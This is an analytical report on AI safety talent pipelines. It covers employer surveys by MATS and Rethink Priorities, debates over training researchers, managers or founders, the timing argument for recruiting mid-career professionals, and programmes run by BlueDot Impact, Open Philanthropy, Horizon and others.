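MATS sorted researchers into three types. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments and use their own ideas to choose what to test. MATS's examples include Evan Hubinger, its first mentor. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to guide the next experiment. MATS's main example is Ethan Perez of Anthropic. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but are better at managing people and projects, or at communicating. MATS named no individual amplifier, but it said that amplifiers staffed most field-building organisations,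 including MATS. It has since described its own research managers as amplifiers.

| Employer or funder | Most wanted | Next | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers | They have a long backlog of experiments |
| Safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers | The founder already has the ideas and can usually manage the team |
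| Safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | The team has outgrown its founders' time to manage it |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors | They prefer proposals that build on existing research agendas |

Few organisations wanted another connector, unless an experienced one with a record of important ideas asked to join. Yet many applicants to MATS and similar programmes hoped to be connectors. MATS concluded that the claim about research leadership was only partly right. It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even they often needed a people manager more than someone with new insights.

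The three types also take different amounts of time to train. MATS thought a technically able person could become a useful iterator fairly quickly with a problem to work on and a supportive community, although a recruit from outside the field might need six months or more. A connector needs to spend years arguing with people who know the subject, and may produce little during that time. Amplifiers mostly learn their skills in ordinary jobs, and organisations often hired them with little background in AI safety. Even so, too few people were coming from other fields or moving up from technical jobs.

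MATS decided to favour iterators when choosing fellows, without selecting against amplifiers. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected in the comments that management was the most important role the team was trying to fill. One of the report's contributors replied that a manager makes room for 5 to 10 more iterators, so a programme should not train equal numbers of each. By this estimate, a team that wants 50 iterators needs only 5 to 10 managers, though it may be unable to hire any iterators until it finds its first manager. The Anthropic team was describing how much one manager would add, not how many managers MATS should train.

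### What the leaders of EA organisations wanted

The Meta Coordination Forum is a meeting of people who run or fund organisations that build the EA community. In 2024 Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 attendees with help from the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. It also sent a shorter survey to other EA organisations, but only seven people replied.

The attendees rated how valuable various skills would be to the EA movement over the next five years, on a scale from 1 to 7. Leadership and strategy scored highest, averaging 6.8. Management, government and policy expertise, and media skills also scored well, while many technical skills scored lower. Philosophical training came last at 3.0, and philosophers had also come last when 80,000 Hours surveyed leaders in 2018.

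The question was about all of EA, and on average the attendees thought that 26.8% of its resources should go to AI safety. A skill that only AI safety teams use could therefore get a low rating even if those teams badly needed it.

Rethink Priorities also asked what new staff were worth. The figures below are averages.

| What the money would have to make up for | Junior | Senior |
| --- | --- | --- |
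| Hiring the second-choice candidate instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Leaving the post empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| The EA community not gaining a person with the same potential as a typical hire | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

The sums in the first row are far smaller than the 2018 medians of $450,000 for a junior hire and $3 million for a senior one, but the two surveys asked different questions, so the drop doesn't show that leaders had come to value their staff less. The 2018 question was about losing a colleague for three years and made no allowance for a replacement. The first question in 2024 compared a candidate with the next-best one, much as 80,000 Hours had proposed after 2018.

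The value of one more applicant depends on which row applies. If the applicant takes a job that the second choice would otherwise have filled, the employer gains about $89,000, and the second choice is free to do something else. If nobody else could have done the job, the employer gains about $272,000. Rethink Priorities used the last row to suggest that a project might justify a budget of $2 million a year if each year it brought in one person who was as promising as a typical junior hire and would not otherwise have joined. But that row comes from a question about a person's potential over a lifetime, and a recruit who cannot find a useful job may never fulfil it.

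### What 25 people can show

If the ratings for a skill had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average from 25 respondents would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way. That is small enough for readers to be confident that the attendees valued leadership more than philosophy, but skills with similar scores could easily rank in a different order in another survey.

The dollar figures are less reliable, because answers to the same question typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. If 19 people say $100,000 and one says $5 million, the average is $345,000, more than three times what nearly everyone said. Rethink Priorities preferred averages because it wanted to estimate the total value of recruiting people, which includes the rare, very valuable hire, but averages are a poor guide to the value of a typical hire.

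Margins of error also assume that respondents are a random sample, but the organisers had invited people with a particular focus on EA's branding and funding. That focus may help explain the high score for media skills. Attendees in 2024 agreed less than those in 2023 that EA should promote AI safety more than its other ideas. The difference was statistically significant, but Rethink Priorities could not tell whether it reflected a change in opinions or just a different set of attendees.

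Attendees had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and two commented that they had felt rushed. One was especially wary of the dollar values, because it is hard to estimate such a number in minutes. A member of the survey team thought confusion was unlikely to be the main problem, since differently worded questions had produced very high values for years. The team member suspected that, if the values were misleading, it was because people gave the answers they thought they should.

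Most of the seven respondents from other organisations said that even their senior staff needed no more than a basic knowledge of EA. A sample of seven is too small to estimate how common this view is among employers.

### Does the pipeline train too many researchers?

Chris Clay had completed a selective pre-university fellowship, then spent six months applying for others without success. His *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* (2025) argued that the people the field neglected most were those who could lead organisations, influence policy or speak to the public, while nearly all its training was for researchers. Of the more than 20 full-time fellowships he knew of, only three were for work other than research. He had spent about 30 hours on the question and said most people he had talked to already agreed with him. He also cited the survey of the 25 forum attendees,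 although it had asked about EA as a whole.

Clay thought the imbalance filtered out good people. Many who now run organisations or work on policy first had to get into a research fellowship that accepted fewer than 5% of applicants. Someone slightly too weak at research to get in might have been outstanding at government work.

A simple model shows how much it could matter whether a fellowship selects for research or management ability. Suppose each ability follows a bell curve among applicants, and a fellowship takes the best 5% at research. If the two abilities are unrelated, the fellows' average management ability will be the same as the average applicant's. If they have a correlation of 0.5, it will be at about the 85th percentile of applicants. A programme that took the best 5% at management would reach about the 98th.

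Clay also worried about how employers compare candidates. He imagined one applicant who did MATS, became a researcher and was promoted to research manager, and another who got a business degree, managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety in mid-career. He expected many employers to see the first applicant as more committed to the mission, even though the fellowship had simply been a step in their research career.

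A commenter who had done a lot of hiring would also choose the first applicant, but for a different reason. The commenter could teach a researcher to be an adequate manager, and had done so, but could not give a business graduate enough technical understanding to decide which research mattered. A former civil servant agreed. They had once taught maths to non-technical people at an EA organisation, and every student dropped out. One failed class is weak evidence, but the argument is strong where a manager also has to set research priorities. In the model's terms, such an employer needs someone good at both research and management, and a research fellowship may be a reasonable place to look.

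The same commenter said it was easy to show enough commitment to get hired, but conceded that employers understand a place at MATS better than most other achievements. The commenter had hired four people who looked less committed to EA than either of Clay's applicants. Two or three of them might not have got through if the person reading their applications had missed what made them stand out.

Another reader suggested a reason there was so little training in operations, the work of keeping an organisation running. A novice researcher seldom does worse than waste a mentor's time, but poor operations work can damage an organisation. Employers may therefore want experienced operations staff but still refuse to train beginners.

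Clay reported that each of the three non-research fellowships accepted at most 2% of applicants. Many people evidently want to do this work, so employers' difficulty hiring cannot be due to a lack of interest. The applicants may lack experience that a short fellowship cannot give them. In MATS's interviews, AI companies and small organisations wanted more researchers who could run experiments. The clearest surplus was of inexperienced people who wanted to develop their own theories.

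### The case for founders

Asking existing employers what they lack cannot measure the need for people to start new organisations. One reader of MATS's report said that asking organisations how many connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about founders.

Ryan Kidd argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025) that the field gave researchers and prolific writers more status than people who start organisations or training programmes. He said researchers also often had better pay and easier access to offices and advisers, so would-be founders became researchers or left. He thought that the sceptical, cautious people most likely to worry about AI were seldom the sort who start companies, and that grantmakers had sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new organisations. Kidd acknowledged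 that he was a founder himself and that he had little evidence for much of the argument.

His main figures concern growth. In the version on the EA Forum, applications to be a MATS fellow were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers at work in the field was growing only 1.25-fold. Kidd hoped that the field would become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. At the current rate it would grow about sixfold:

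1.25⁸ ≈ 6

Tenfold growth would take about 33% a year, and hundredfold growth about 78%. The gap between the number of applicants and the number of researchers suggests that something limits how many people the field can absorb, but that could be a lack of money, managers or good applicants as easily as a lack of founders.

One critic replied that anyone who simply wanted to put more people to work could join a large employer such as Anthropic and help it recruit. Kidd thought a great founder would add more by starting a new research organisation or training programme. Another commenter agreed with him, arguing that an employee adds only the difference between their work and that of the next-best candidate, whereas without a founder the organisation and its jobs might not exist.

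The critic also thought that Kidd had underestimated the danger of growing quickly. Kidd believed that programmes could reject weak applicants. The critic answered that people who want to get in will learn how to impress the selectors, which makes every test less informative. Kidd said that MATS had become more selective, accepting 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but 4.3% in summer 2025, and that measures of fellows' technical ability had risen. But the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were trying to game the system, and the critic cared less about technical ability than about whether fellows understood the risks. The critic claimed that half of fellows could no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd disagreed. Someone who had attended a cohort in 2023 and another in 2025 guessed that quality had slipped a little. They had met some fellows in 2025 who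 had barely considered the risk, but thought most were very concerned.

The most damaging objection to recruiting founders is that founding is a poor job for beginners. A commenter pointed out that founders constantly have to judge what is worth doing, with no mentor to ask and often no clear sign when they are wrong, and struggled to name a successful AI safety organisation without a highly experienced co-founder. In response to similar criticism, Kidd said that founders should test their plans on other people but need not publish research first.

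A founder's mistakes can also multiply. Someone who helped MIRI recruit at its workshops for computer scientists remembered a participant who at first seemed uninterested in AI safety but later decided to work on it. A few months after that, the participant left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI. The recruiter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

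### One shortage or several?

Research leads, managers and founders are usually experienced, so employers and critics may all have noticed the same shortage. The forum attendees typically valued senior hires four to five times as much as junior ones. Some people also fill more than one of these roles. For example, MATS listed Buck Shlegeris as a connector, and Kidd listed him among the founders who do a lot of research.

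But experience in one role does not always prepare someone for another. Several growing organisations told MATS that they wanted a manager with a strong research vision, but found that such people tended to be bad at compromise. They instead chose people who could work with others and left the vision to their existing leaders. If they were right, few connectors would become the managers these organisations needed, even after another ten years of research.

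People can also gain some kinds of experience outside the field. Someone who has managed engineers at a bank already knows how to give feedback and notice when a project is late. But judging which AI safety experiment is worth three months of work takes long familiarity with the research. The replies to Clay show that some managers need this judgement too, though others may not. According to a contributor to MATS's report, Google DeepMind has people managers as well as research leads, so one person does not have to do both jobs.

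The findings therefore fit two overlapping shortages better than one. The field had too few people with years of experience in AI safety and too few who could run teams. A good founder of a research organisation needs both kinds of experience, or one kind and a co-founder with the other. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a later review of the evidence, also concludes that technical training supplied young researchers well but the field lacked senior ones to guide them. It cites MATS's figure that 10% of alumni from before 2025 had founded an AI safety organisation, so research fellowships produce some founders.

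Relieving one shortage can make another worse. If a researcher who supervises six people leaves to start an organisation and nobody can take over her team, the new organisation has to employ more than six people before the field gains any supervised places.

### Training for jobs two years away

Employers usually describe the jobs they want to fill now, but a student who starts an introductory course today might need two years of courses, fellowships and applications to be ready for one. MATS's interviewees disagreed about what they would need in future, and MATS warned that its ranking applied only to the present.

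Demand for a skill can change while someone is learning it. EA organisations wanted web developers and engineers in 2016, but 80,000 Hours found that by 2018 web development and engineering were among the skills leaders mentioned least, probably because the community already had enough people with them.

Training programmes can also cause a surplus by acting on the same advice. Suppose employers report 30 vacancies for managers, and five programmes each respond by training 20 people. Two years later, 100 people are looking for management jobs, and employers have already filled some of the 30 posts by promoting their own staff. Each programme responded sensibly to the survey, but none knew what the others were doing.

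The MATS contributor who replied to the Anthropic team predicted that the company would relax its requirements for managers if a lack of them seriously slowed its growth. Small organisations told MATS that they had little need for amplifiers, partly because they were short of money. A large grant could leave such an organisation badly in need of a manager within a year. Some people who run training programmes think AI may automate safety research sooner than most other work, in which case demand for iterators could fall first.

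Employers' answers are most useful for planning training that people can finish before demand changes. A programme of a few weeks for experienced managers can respond to this year's vacancies. For people who are years from a job, teaching skills with several uses is safer. This is partly why MATS favoured iterators, who with enough experience often suit jobs meant for connectors. Kidd's emphasis changed within 18 months of the report, when he told the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest gains in field-building would come from amplifiers. In late 2025, MATS held another 23 interviews with employers and funders.

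## Why recruiters turned to people in mid-career, 2023 to 2025

A student who needs several years of training can't help much if the most important work has to happen before the training ends. Recruiters took this problem more seriously between 2023 and 2025 because many people had shortened their AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI systems will reach a stated level of capability. Some recruiters began to look beyond students to mid-career professionals, people with roughly five or more years of work experience outside the field.

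The shortest AI timelines left almost no room for training. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Someone who started a degree that autumn would still have been an undergraduate then. Forethought gives the researcher Ege Erdil as an example of those who expected a much longer wait.

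Governments had also begun to hire. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and a month later *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See*, by Julian Hazell of Open Philanthropy, described the people he hoped would enter the field. A student can learn the arguments about AI risk in a few months, but usually needs years inside government to learn how a ministry drafts a law or negotiates a treaty. BlueDot Impact, which runs the course that began as AGI Safety Fundamentals, argued in 2024 that governments struggled to attract the best people and trained their staff badly or not at all. If so, it could be quicker to teach existing officials about AI than to prepare students for government jobs.

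The shortage of managers that employers reported was a further reason, since most managers learn to manage in ordinary jobs.

### The timing argument in numbers

A simple formula captures the argument about time:

contribution = yearly output × (T − L)

T is the number of years left in which the work is useful, and L is the number of years a recruit spends in training. Anyone whose training lasts longer than T contributes nothing. In an example with invented numbers, a student needs four years of training (L = 4), an experienced engineer needs six months (L = 0.5), and each then does one unit of useful work a year.

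If four years remain, the engineer contributes 3.5 units and the student contributes nothing. If 15 years remain, the engineer contributes 14.5 units and the student 11. The engineer leads by 3.5 units in both cases, so longer timelines alone don't make the student the better recruit. At 15 years, though, the lead is small enough relative to their totals that another advantage of the student's could outweigh it.

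Higher output is one such advantage. Suppose the longer training lets the student do 1.5 units a year.

| Years left | Engineer, 1 unit a year | Student, 1 unit a year | Student, 1.5 units a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 10.5 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 14.5 | 11 | 16.5 |

The more productive student draws level at 11 years and is the better recruit if more time remains than that.

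Cost can reverse the result much sooner. Suppose that recruiting a student costs $5,000, recruiting an engineer costs $20,000, and each does one unit of work a year once they start. With $100,000, a recruiter can get 20 students or five engineers. If 15 years remain, the students contribute 220 units and the engineers 72.5. If four years remain, the students contribute nothing and the engineers 17.5. The students contribute more than the engineers if more than about 5.2 years remain.

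The training times are also questionable. Six months of full-time study is about 1,000 hours. An engineer who keeps her job and studies for five hours a week would need four years to do that much, as long as the student needs. Someone in the last year of a computer science degree might be ready for a job within a year. With four years left, this final-year student would contribute three units, nearly as much as the engineer.

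Recruiters don't know how many years remain, so they have to weigh the possibilities. Suppose a recruiter thinks either four or 15 years are left, and that the student would do 1.5 units of work a year. The student is the better choice only if the chance of four years is below about 36%. A recruiter who puts that chance at 40% should choose the engineer, even though 15 years is more likely. If each year of work is worth three times as much when time is short, perhaps because few other people are ready to help, the threshold falls to 16%.

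The formula also assumes that the two recruits compete for the same money, but a field short of managers may need to recruit experienced people before it can make good use of students.

### What 80,000 Hours changed

80,000 Hours announced a change of strategy on 20 March 2025 in Bowerman's *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). It thought AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also saw a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms were settled.

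80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it had kept writing about other causes. According to its post *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, it would now publish almost nothing new unless the work helped AGI go well. It would keep its old articles online and continue to list other jobs on its job board, but with a higher bar. It also planned to do more headunting, or contacting people who looked promising for particular jobs. It suggested that readers check whether their plans fit when they expected AGI to arrive, and consider work that would pay off sooner.

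80,000 Hours did not mention mid-career people as a target in its announcement. Headhunting probably favours them, since an employer with a vacancy wants someone who can start soon. But 80,000 Hours was mainly changing what it worked on and how fast. It also went ahead with a book version of its general career guide, partly to reach more people.

80,000 Hours did shift its focus to AI, which now dominates its list of problems. The change was smaller for its career advisers, who already prioritized people interested in AI risk. 80,000 Hours also still encourages recruiting young people. Its *AI safety fieldbuilding* recommends career services for recent graduates as well as experienced professionals, and points out that university groups can "drastically increase" how many students enter the field.

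One reader in the EA Forum discussion of the announcement wanted 80,000 Hours to start a separate organisation for AI and keep the original one covering all causes. The reader thought newer projects could not quickly replace a service that had spent 13 years earning people's trust. The reader also argued that if AGI was five years away, the world needed people who had spent their careers on nuclear risk doing their best work immediately, whether or not they agreed about AGI. This extends the timing argument to causes other than AI, where short timelines also favour people who are already trained.

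A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours might reach its traditional audience less well, which could even reduce its impact on AI. But if it stayed broad, the staff member said, it would miss people it had never reached and would not be honest about how urgent it thought the problem was. 80,000 Hours called the strategy a bet and said it would look for signs that it was failing, but did not commit to a date or threshold for changing course.

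### BlueDot Impact's audience and pace

BlueDot Impact wanted professionals before it decided that time was short. In early 2024, it explained in *Who we are* that its courses took about five hours a week for two or three months because it expected the most skilled and ambitious people to already have demanding jobs. That year it also told donors that it wanted to train "influential decision-makers" in government and industry.

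Its experience with students strengthened this preference. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, compared participants at different stages of their careers:

| Participants | Average sessions attended | Average scheduled sessions missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professionals | 7.6 | 1.8 |
| Undergraduates | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| High school students | 4.5 | 3.4 |

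Undergraduates also asked to switch groups unusually often, which took up staff time. Jones planned to keep prioritizing professionals and to give undergraduates less priority. His reasons were practical, and he did not mention AI timelines. He suspected that professionals had more regular schedules, and that those who chose to take an online course were more serious than the average undergraduate.

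Experience was less of an advantage in projects than in attendance. PhD students had the highest rate of high-quality projects, at 27%, while postdoctoral researchers and professors had the lowest, at 6%. Jones decided to favour PhD students as well. Many of the best participants had senior jobs and little spare time, and some saw no need for a project because they already did similar work for their employers. The low rate of good projects may therefore be a poor guide to how useful senior people would be in the field, though it does show that people with the right experience may not have time to use it.

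BlueDot Impact made a bigger change in 2025. After interviewing more than 50 experts, it planned separate courses for four audiences: leaders and entrepreneurs, policymakers, people who build defences such as secure infrastructure, and machine learning engineers. It said that o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had announced in December 2024, had convinced it that AI progress would not slow down and that its existing courses were too narrow for what was coming. It wanted treaty negotiators, chip security experts and crisis responders as well as alignment researchers. Many of these jobs require experience that a course can't provide, so BlueDot had to find people who already had it.

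Later that year BlueDot Impact estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and said the number should reach 100,000 by 2030, which would require the field to more than double every year for five years. BlueDot also began to look for founders, and said it was "targeting serial entrepreneurs rather than junior talent" for one experiment.

BlueDot also shortened its courses. In 2024, participants spent eight weeks on readings and discussions and another four on a project. By the summer of 2025, BlueDot was advertising *Intro to Transformative AI*, a five-day intensive course. Most of its courses now take about 25 hours, spread over either five days or five weeks. An engineer can take the five-day version during a week's holiday, though a student can also take it between terms.

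BlueDot acted on its plans. It changed its courses and their length, and its new *AGI Strategy* course soon attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million. But BlueDot was adding to its earlier audience more than replacing it. *AGI Strategy* is open to serious newcomers as well as experts in policy, security, operations and engineering, and the governance course is partly for people starting a policy career. BlueDot also reached many students indirectly. In 2024 about 100 student groups were running their own versions of its courses, and BlueDot planned to let them use its teaching platform.

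### Open Philanthropy's transition funding

An engineer who can study for only a few hours a week loses most of the advantage that the timing argument gives her. A grant that lets her leave her job could restore it. Open Philanthropy already had a suitable fund, but had started it in 2020 mainly to pay for graduate study and called it the "early-career funding program".

By December 2023, Open Philanthropy had renamed one of its funds and opened it to people at any stage of their careers. *Career development and transition funding* gives ten examples of people the fund might support. They include a former senior machine learning engineer who wants six months to study and explore options, an experienced management consultant who wants three months, and a professor who wants a year's sabbatical. Most of the others are students, recent graduates or people who want to go back to university.

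The fund's managers intended a smaller change than the new name suggests. They said in Open Philanthropy's announcement that they had already been supporting many activities besides graduate study. They had not changed their minds about its value, and expected it to remain a large share of their grants. Still, a three-year degree is a slow route for someone who expects AGI within five years.

Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions* reports $6,725,013 in grants for 2022 to 2024, and Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* reports $7,486,651 for 2022 to 2025, as of June 2025. Neither breaks its total down by career stage, so the totals don't show how far the fund shifted towards older applicants.

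The people the fund presents as its successes were fairly early in their careers. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* describes four:

- Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft. The grant paid for a master's degree in machine learning, and she later joined Britain's AI Security Institute, as the AI Safety Institute is now called.
- Bryce Cai had co-founded a biology software company in 2021. He used his grant for a career change that led to a job testing whether AI systems could help people misuse biology.
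- Robi Rahman had spent three years earning to give and was finishing a master's degree. He went on to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and then to MIRI.
- Cecil Abungu moved from constitutional law to AI governance with one grant and received another for his PhD.

None of the profiles describes someone with 10 or 20 years of experience. But the profiles are weak evidence about the wider intake, because the funder chose them and three of the four people appear to have received their first grants before the fund changed its name. Cai is probably the only one who benefited from the new rules, although a recent founder might have qualified under the old ones.

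Cai estimated that his move would have taken several months longer without the grant. In the invented example, an engineer who can study full-time for six months instead of part-time for four years gains 3.5 years of useful work. If that engineer would otherwise have to wait, a grant for living expenses could help far more than another course.

Open Philanthropy kept funding student recruitment too. In a 2025 call for proposals, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, it gave a London meetup for mid-career professionals as an example of a project it might support and directed university groups to a separate application page.

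In 2020 the Centre for Effective Altruism had not planned to reach mid-career professionals. By 2025 the effective altruism movement's website advertised *Make your high-impact career pivot*, a four-day online bootcamp "for accomplished professionals". But all these organisations left better evidence of whom they invited than of who came. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, published information on the field's workforce has many gaps, and the only available sources are often outdated or unreliable. The safest reading is that recruiters added ways in for experienced people while most of the older routes for students stayed open.

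### The case for continuing to recruit students

Students are easier to reach in large numbers than professionals. An organiser can email a whole university and book a room on campus, while the professionals she wants may work for hundreds of employers. When BlueDot first advertised on LinkedIn, Jones found that people who came through the adverts had the highest drop-out rate of any group, at 33%, and none became what he counted as a strong participant. The numbers were small, and he thought the next round did at least ten times better per dollar. Even so, most of the people BlueDot accepted had come through a recommendation, which a recruiter can't simply buy.

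Students also have less to give up. A professional may have a mortgage and children, and a move into AI safety may mean lower pay or a more junior job. A student choosing between two PhD topics can easily pick the more useful one, and that choice may influence decades of work. This is why many people Open Philanthropy surveyed in 2020 wished they had heard of EA before choosing a degree. If short timelines turn out to be wrong, a recruiter who ignored students will have missed people when their plans were easiest to change.

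Newcomers can also become useful sooner than the example assumes. BlueDot Impact followed up the people who took its alignment course in January 2022. When they started, 18 of them (5%) worked on AI safety. Two years later, 123 did (37%). BlueDot gave the course much of the credit, but the field grew quickly in those years and some of these people would have found jobs anyway. The figures also combine students with older participants. Still, many people who were not in the field at the start of 2022 had jobs in it by 2024, early enough to do useful work even if AGI arrives in 2030.

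The history Acelas traced gives a reason for patience. EA university groups and early courses produced most of their benefit from 2022 on, when AI attracted wide attention. A recruiter who had expected AGI by 2022 would have had little reason to start those groups in 2018, and the field would have had fewer people ready when the jobs appeared.

Student recruitment may also be hard to restart after a break. Experienced engineers will still be there in three years, but student organisers graduate, and 80,000 Hours warns that university groups can easily fall apart without strong leaders. A recruiter who is unsure about timelines therefore has a reason to keep some groups going even while spending most of the money on professionals.

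Forecasts have since moved in both directions. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved their estimates earlier. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, the medians had moved later by July 2026, when forecasters put the first general AI system at October 2032. A student who began four years of training in October 2026 would finish two years before that date. If useful work stopped in October 2032 and both recruits did one unit a year, the student would contribute two units and the engineer 5.5. But if four students cost as much to recruit as one engineer, the students would contribute more for the same money, eight units in total.

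## Programmes for experienced entrants and quick placement, 2023 to 2026

When time is short, experienced people have an advantage only if they can start useful work within months. Many had skills that AI safety organisations wanted but knew nobody in the field and could not tell which jobs suited them. Between 2023 and 2026, several organisations tried to get them into work faster through advice, introductions, short events and paid placements.

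### Advice and introductions

Successif and High Impact Professionals both advise people who want to change careers. Successif works only with mid-career and senior professionals who want to reduce risks from AI. Its advisers usually have several calls with each person and help them decide how much to study, whether to volunteer and when to focus on applications. High Impact Professionals covers a wider range of causes and runs the six-week online Impact Accelerator Program. In *Lateral Workshop applications*, Jacob Brinton recommends both organisations for free advice.

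Advisers can save people months of looking in the wrong places, but they cannot create vacancies, and their time is limited. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 article based on interviews with 18 experienced professionals and seven organisation leaders and recruiters, reports that job-matching organisations were struggling to keep up with demand.

Some recruiters tried to match people using records that employers already had. Fellowships and employers assess thousands of applicants each year, but they share what they learn through personal referrals and spreadsheets in a dozen formats. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes a shared directory called Talent Commons, which Bryan Sukidi was building at Kairos, the organisation that runs SPAR. Applicants agree to have their data included, and hiring managers can search the records of every participating organisation.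 MATS and Constellation were helping with an early pilot. The directory could help other employers find a strong candidate who narrowly missed one job, but it can't help someone who has never applied to a participating organisation.

An ordinary job advertisement can also bring experienced people in, reversing the usual pipeline, in which a course comes before the job. In a comment on Roman's *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a mid-career grantmaker wrote that they had been vaguely aware of EA and AI safety for years, but became serious about AI safety only after seeing well-paid vacancies at Coefficient Giving on LinkedIn. They then took a BlueDot course and contacted a former classmate who worked at Coefficient Giving.

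### Generalists and founders

The Generator Residency trains generalists, who manage projects, recruit staff, run events or assist senior leaders. Kairos and Constellation ran its first round in Berkeley in the summer of 2026, with 27 residents. They designed it largely for capable people early in their careers, who had no programme like MATS to prepare them for this work. Residents spent the first few weeks meeting people in the field and refining a proposal, then carried out a project with advice from experienced generalists and researchers. They were paid $6,000 a month plus housing and travel, according to the Effective Altruism website, and could also draw on project budgets.

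Kairos and Constellation hoped that most residents who wanted a full-time job would have one within a year. The first round ended in late August 2026, so it is too early to know whether they will. Some residents were already doing the work they hoped to be hired for. Matt Handzel, for example, was chief of staff at a new organisation, where he mostly wrote job descriptions and looked for candidates. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten AI safety managers and found that people promoted to management typically got no training, so he started a workshop series for them. Other residents set up programmes for experienced recruits, including the Lateral Workshop, Praxis, the Longitude DC Intensive and M3.

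Founders had several routes by then. BlueDot ran a one-week incubator. The new MATS track for founders and field-builders lasts ten weeks, pays $5,000 a month and covers housing, meals and travel, according to the *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announcement. Constellation was preparing to relaunch its incubator on a larger scale. Sean Ahrens, a Generator resident who helped with the incubator's last two rounds, looked for founders outside the field, at events for start-up alumni and events for people seeking co-founders.

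Some experienced people started their own projects because they couldn't get a job. Of the professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, five had turned to independent work after trying for a long time to enter the field by the recognised routes, and three more were exploring it. Some of them registered companies or launched consultancies. One interviewee worried that this would produce many disconnected projects when the field might gain more from helping good existing ones to grow, but also thought that trying many things at once might be the best strategy, since nobody knew what would work.

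### Into government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service helps people move into AI policy in Washington. Its main programme, the Horizon Fellowship, places people with technical expertise in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Offices gain experts they might struggle to recruit, and the experts learn how government works from the inside.

Horizon also runs shorter programmes for people who are still deciding. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) advertised a three-day event in August 2026, which Horizon held with the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Participants meet officials, congressional staff and researchers, and Horizon pays for travel and accommodation. The previous year's workshop had 42 participants. A guide for Washington interns by Jarom, a Horizon staff member, also advertised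 Horizon's part-time Career Accelerator, which offers individual mentoring and help with applications. People at any career stage can take part remotely, so they don't have to move to Washington before deciding whether to work there.

Manon Kempermann and Damin Curtis planned the Longitude DC Intensive for 15 early- or mid-career technical AI safety professionals who might move into policy. Over eight days, participants learn how American AI policy works, meet people who make it and plan what to do next. According to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, the organisers also offer support afterwards.

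Longitude redirects people who are already in the field, so it can strengthen policy work without increasing the number of people in AI safety. Kempermann and Curtis thought far too few technical people were helping the US government prepare for advanced AI. MATS fellows had generally preferred research to government work, and Longitude tests whether eight days in Washington can change that preference. If it does, research teams will have to replace the people who leave.

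### Champion debaters by invitation

Praxis selected people for proven ability and then tried to interest them in AI safety. Chanden Climaco and Saul Munn invited 40 of the best competitive debaters of the past two decades, including 20 national champions, to a weekend in August 2026 at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. Speakers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Coefficient Giving and elsewhere were to introduce them to the field. Climaco wrote beforehand that he hoped the debaters would "be convinced", and he asked organisations that wanted to hire such people to get in touch.

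Championship results are a public record of performance against strong opponents, so the organisers could find talented people without reading thousands of applications. Debaters can also think quickly and explain an argument to strangers, which is useful in policy and communications. But they often have to defend an assigned side, so their results don't show how well they decide what to believe. A persuasive newcomer who has learned the field's arguments in a weekend could also spread a simplified version widely. This is the Centre for Effective Altruism's worry about fidelity, though two days of conversation convey ideas much more faithfully than a newspaper headline.

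Someone who enjoys the weekend still needs a reason to leave their current career. It would be useful to publish how many of the 40 took AI safety jobs and how many were still in them a year later.

### A step between the first course and a job

Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton designed the Lateral Workshop, a three-day event in Berkeley in September 2026, for people who had already succeeded in another field. *Announcing Lateral Workshop for experienced professionals* argues that such people usually have useful skills but lack contacts, free time to study and a clear idea of where they could contribute.

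According to the announcement, a young researcher can go from a BlueDot course to ARENA, SPAR and MATS, and then to a junior job, while someone who wants to work in operations can take the same first course but must then "get hired, somehow". Students also have university groups, where they pick up the field's ideas and meet others with the same plans, but there is no equivalent for professionals.

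Lifland and Brinton proposed to fill this gap as follows:

1. Applicants first gain a working knowledge of AI safety, for example from a course or a podcast.
2. At the workshop, people from AI safety organisations explain what their jobs involve and meet participants individually and in small groups.
3. Participants learn about salaries and grants for career changes, and work out how their skills could be useful.
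4. The organisers hold online sessions and check on participants' progress afterwards.

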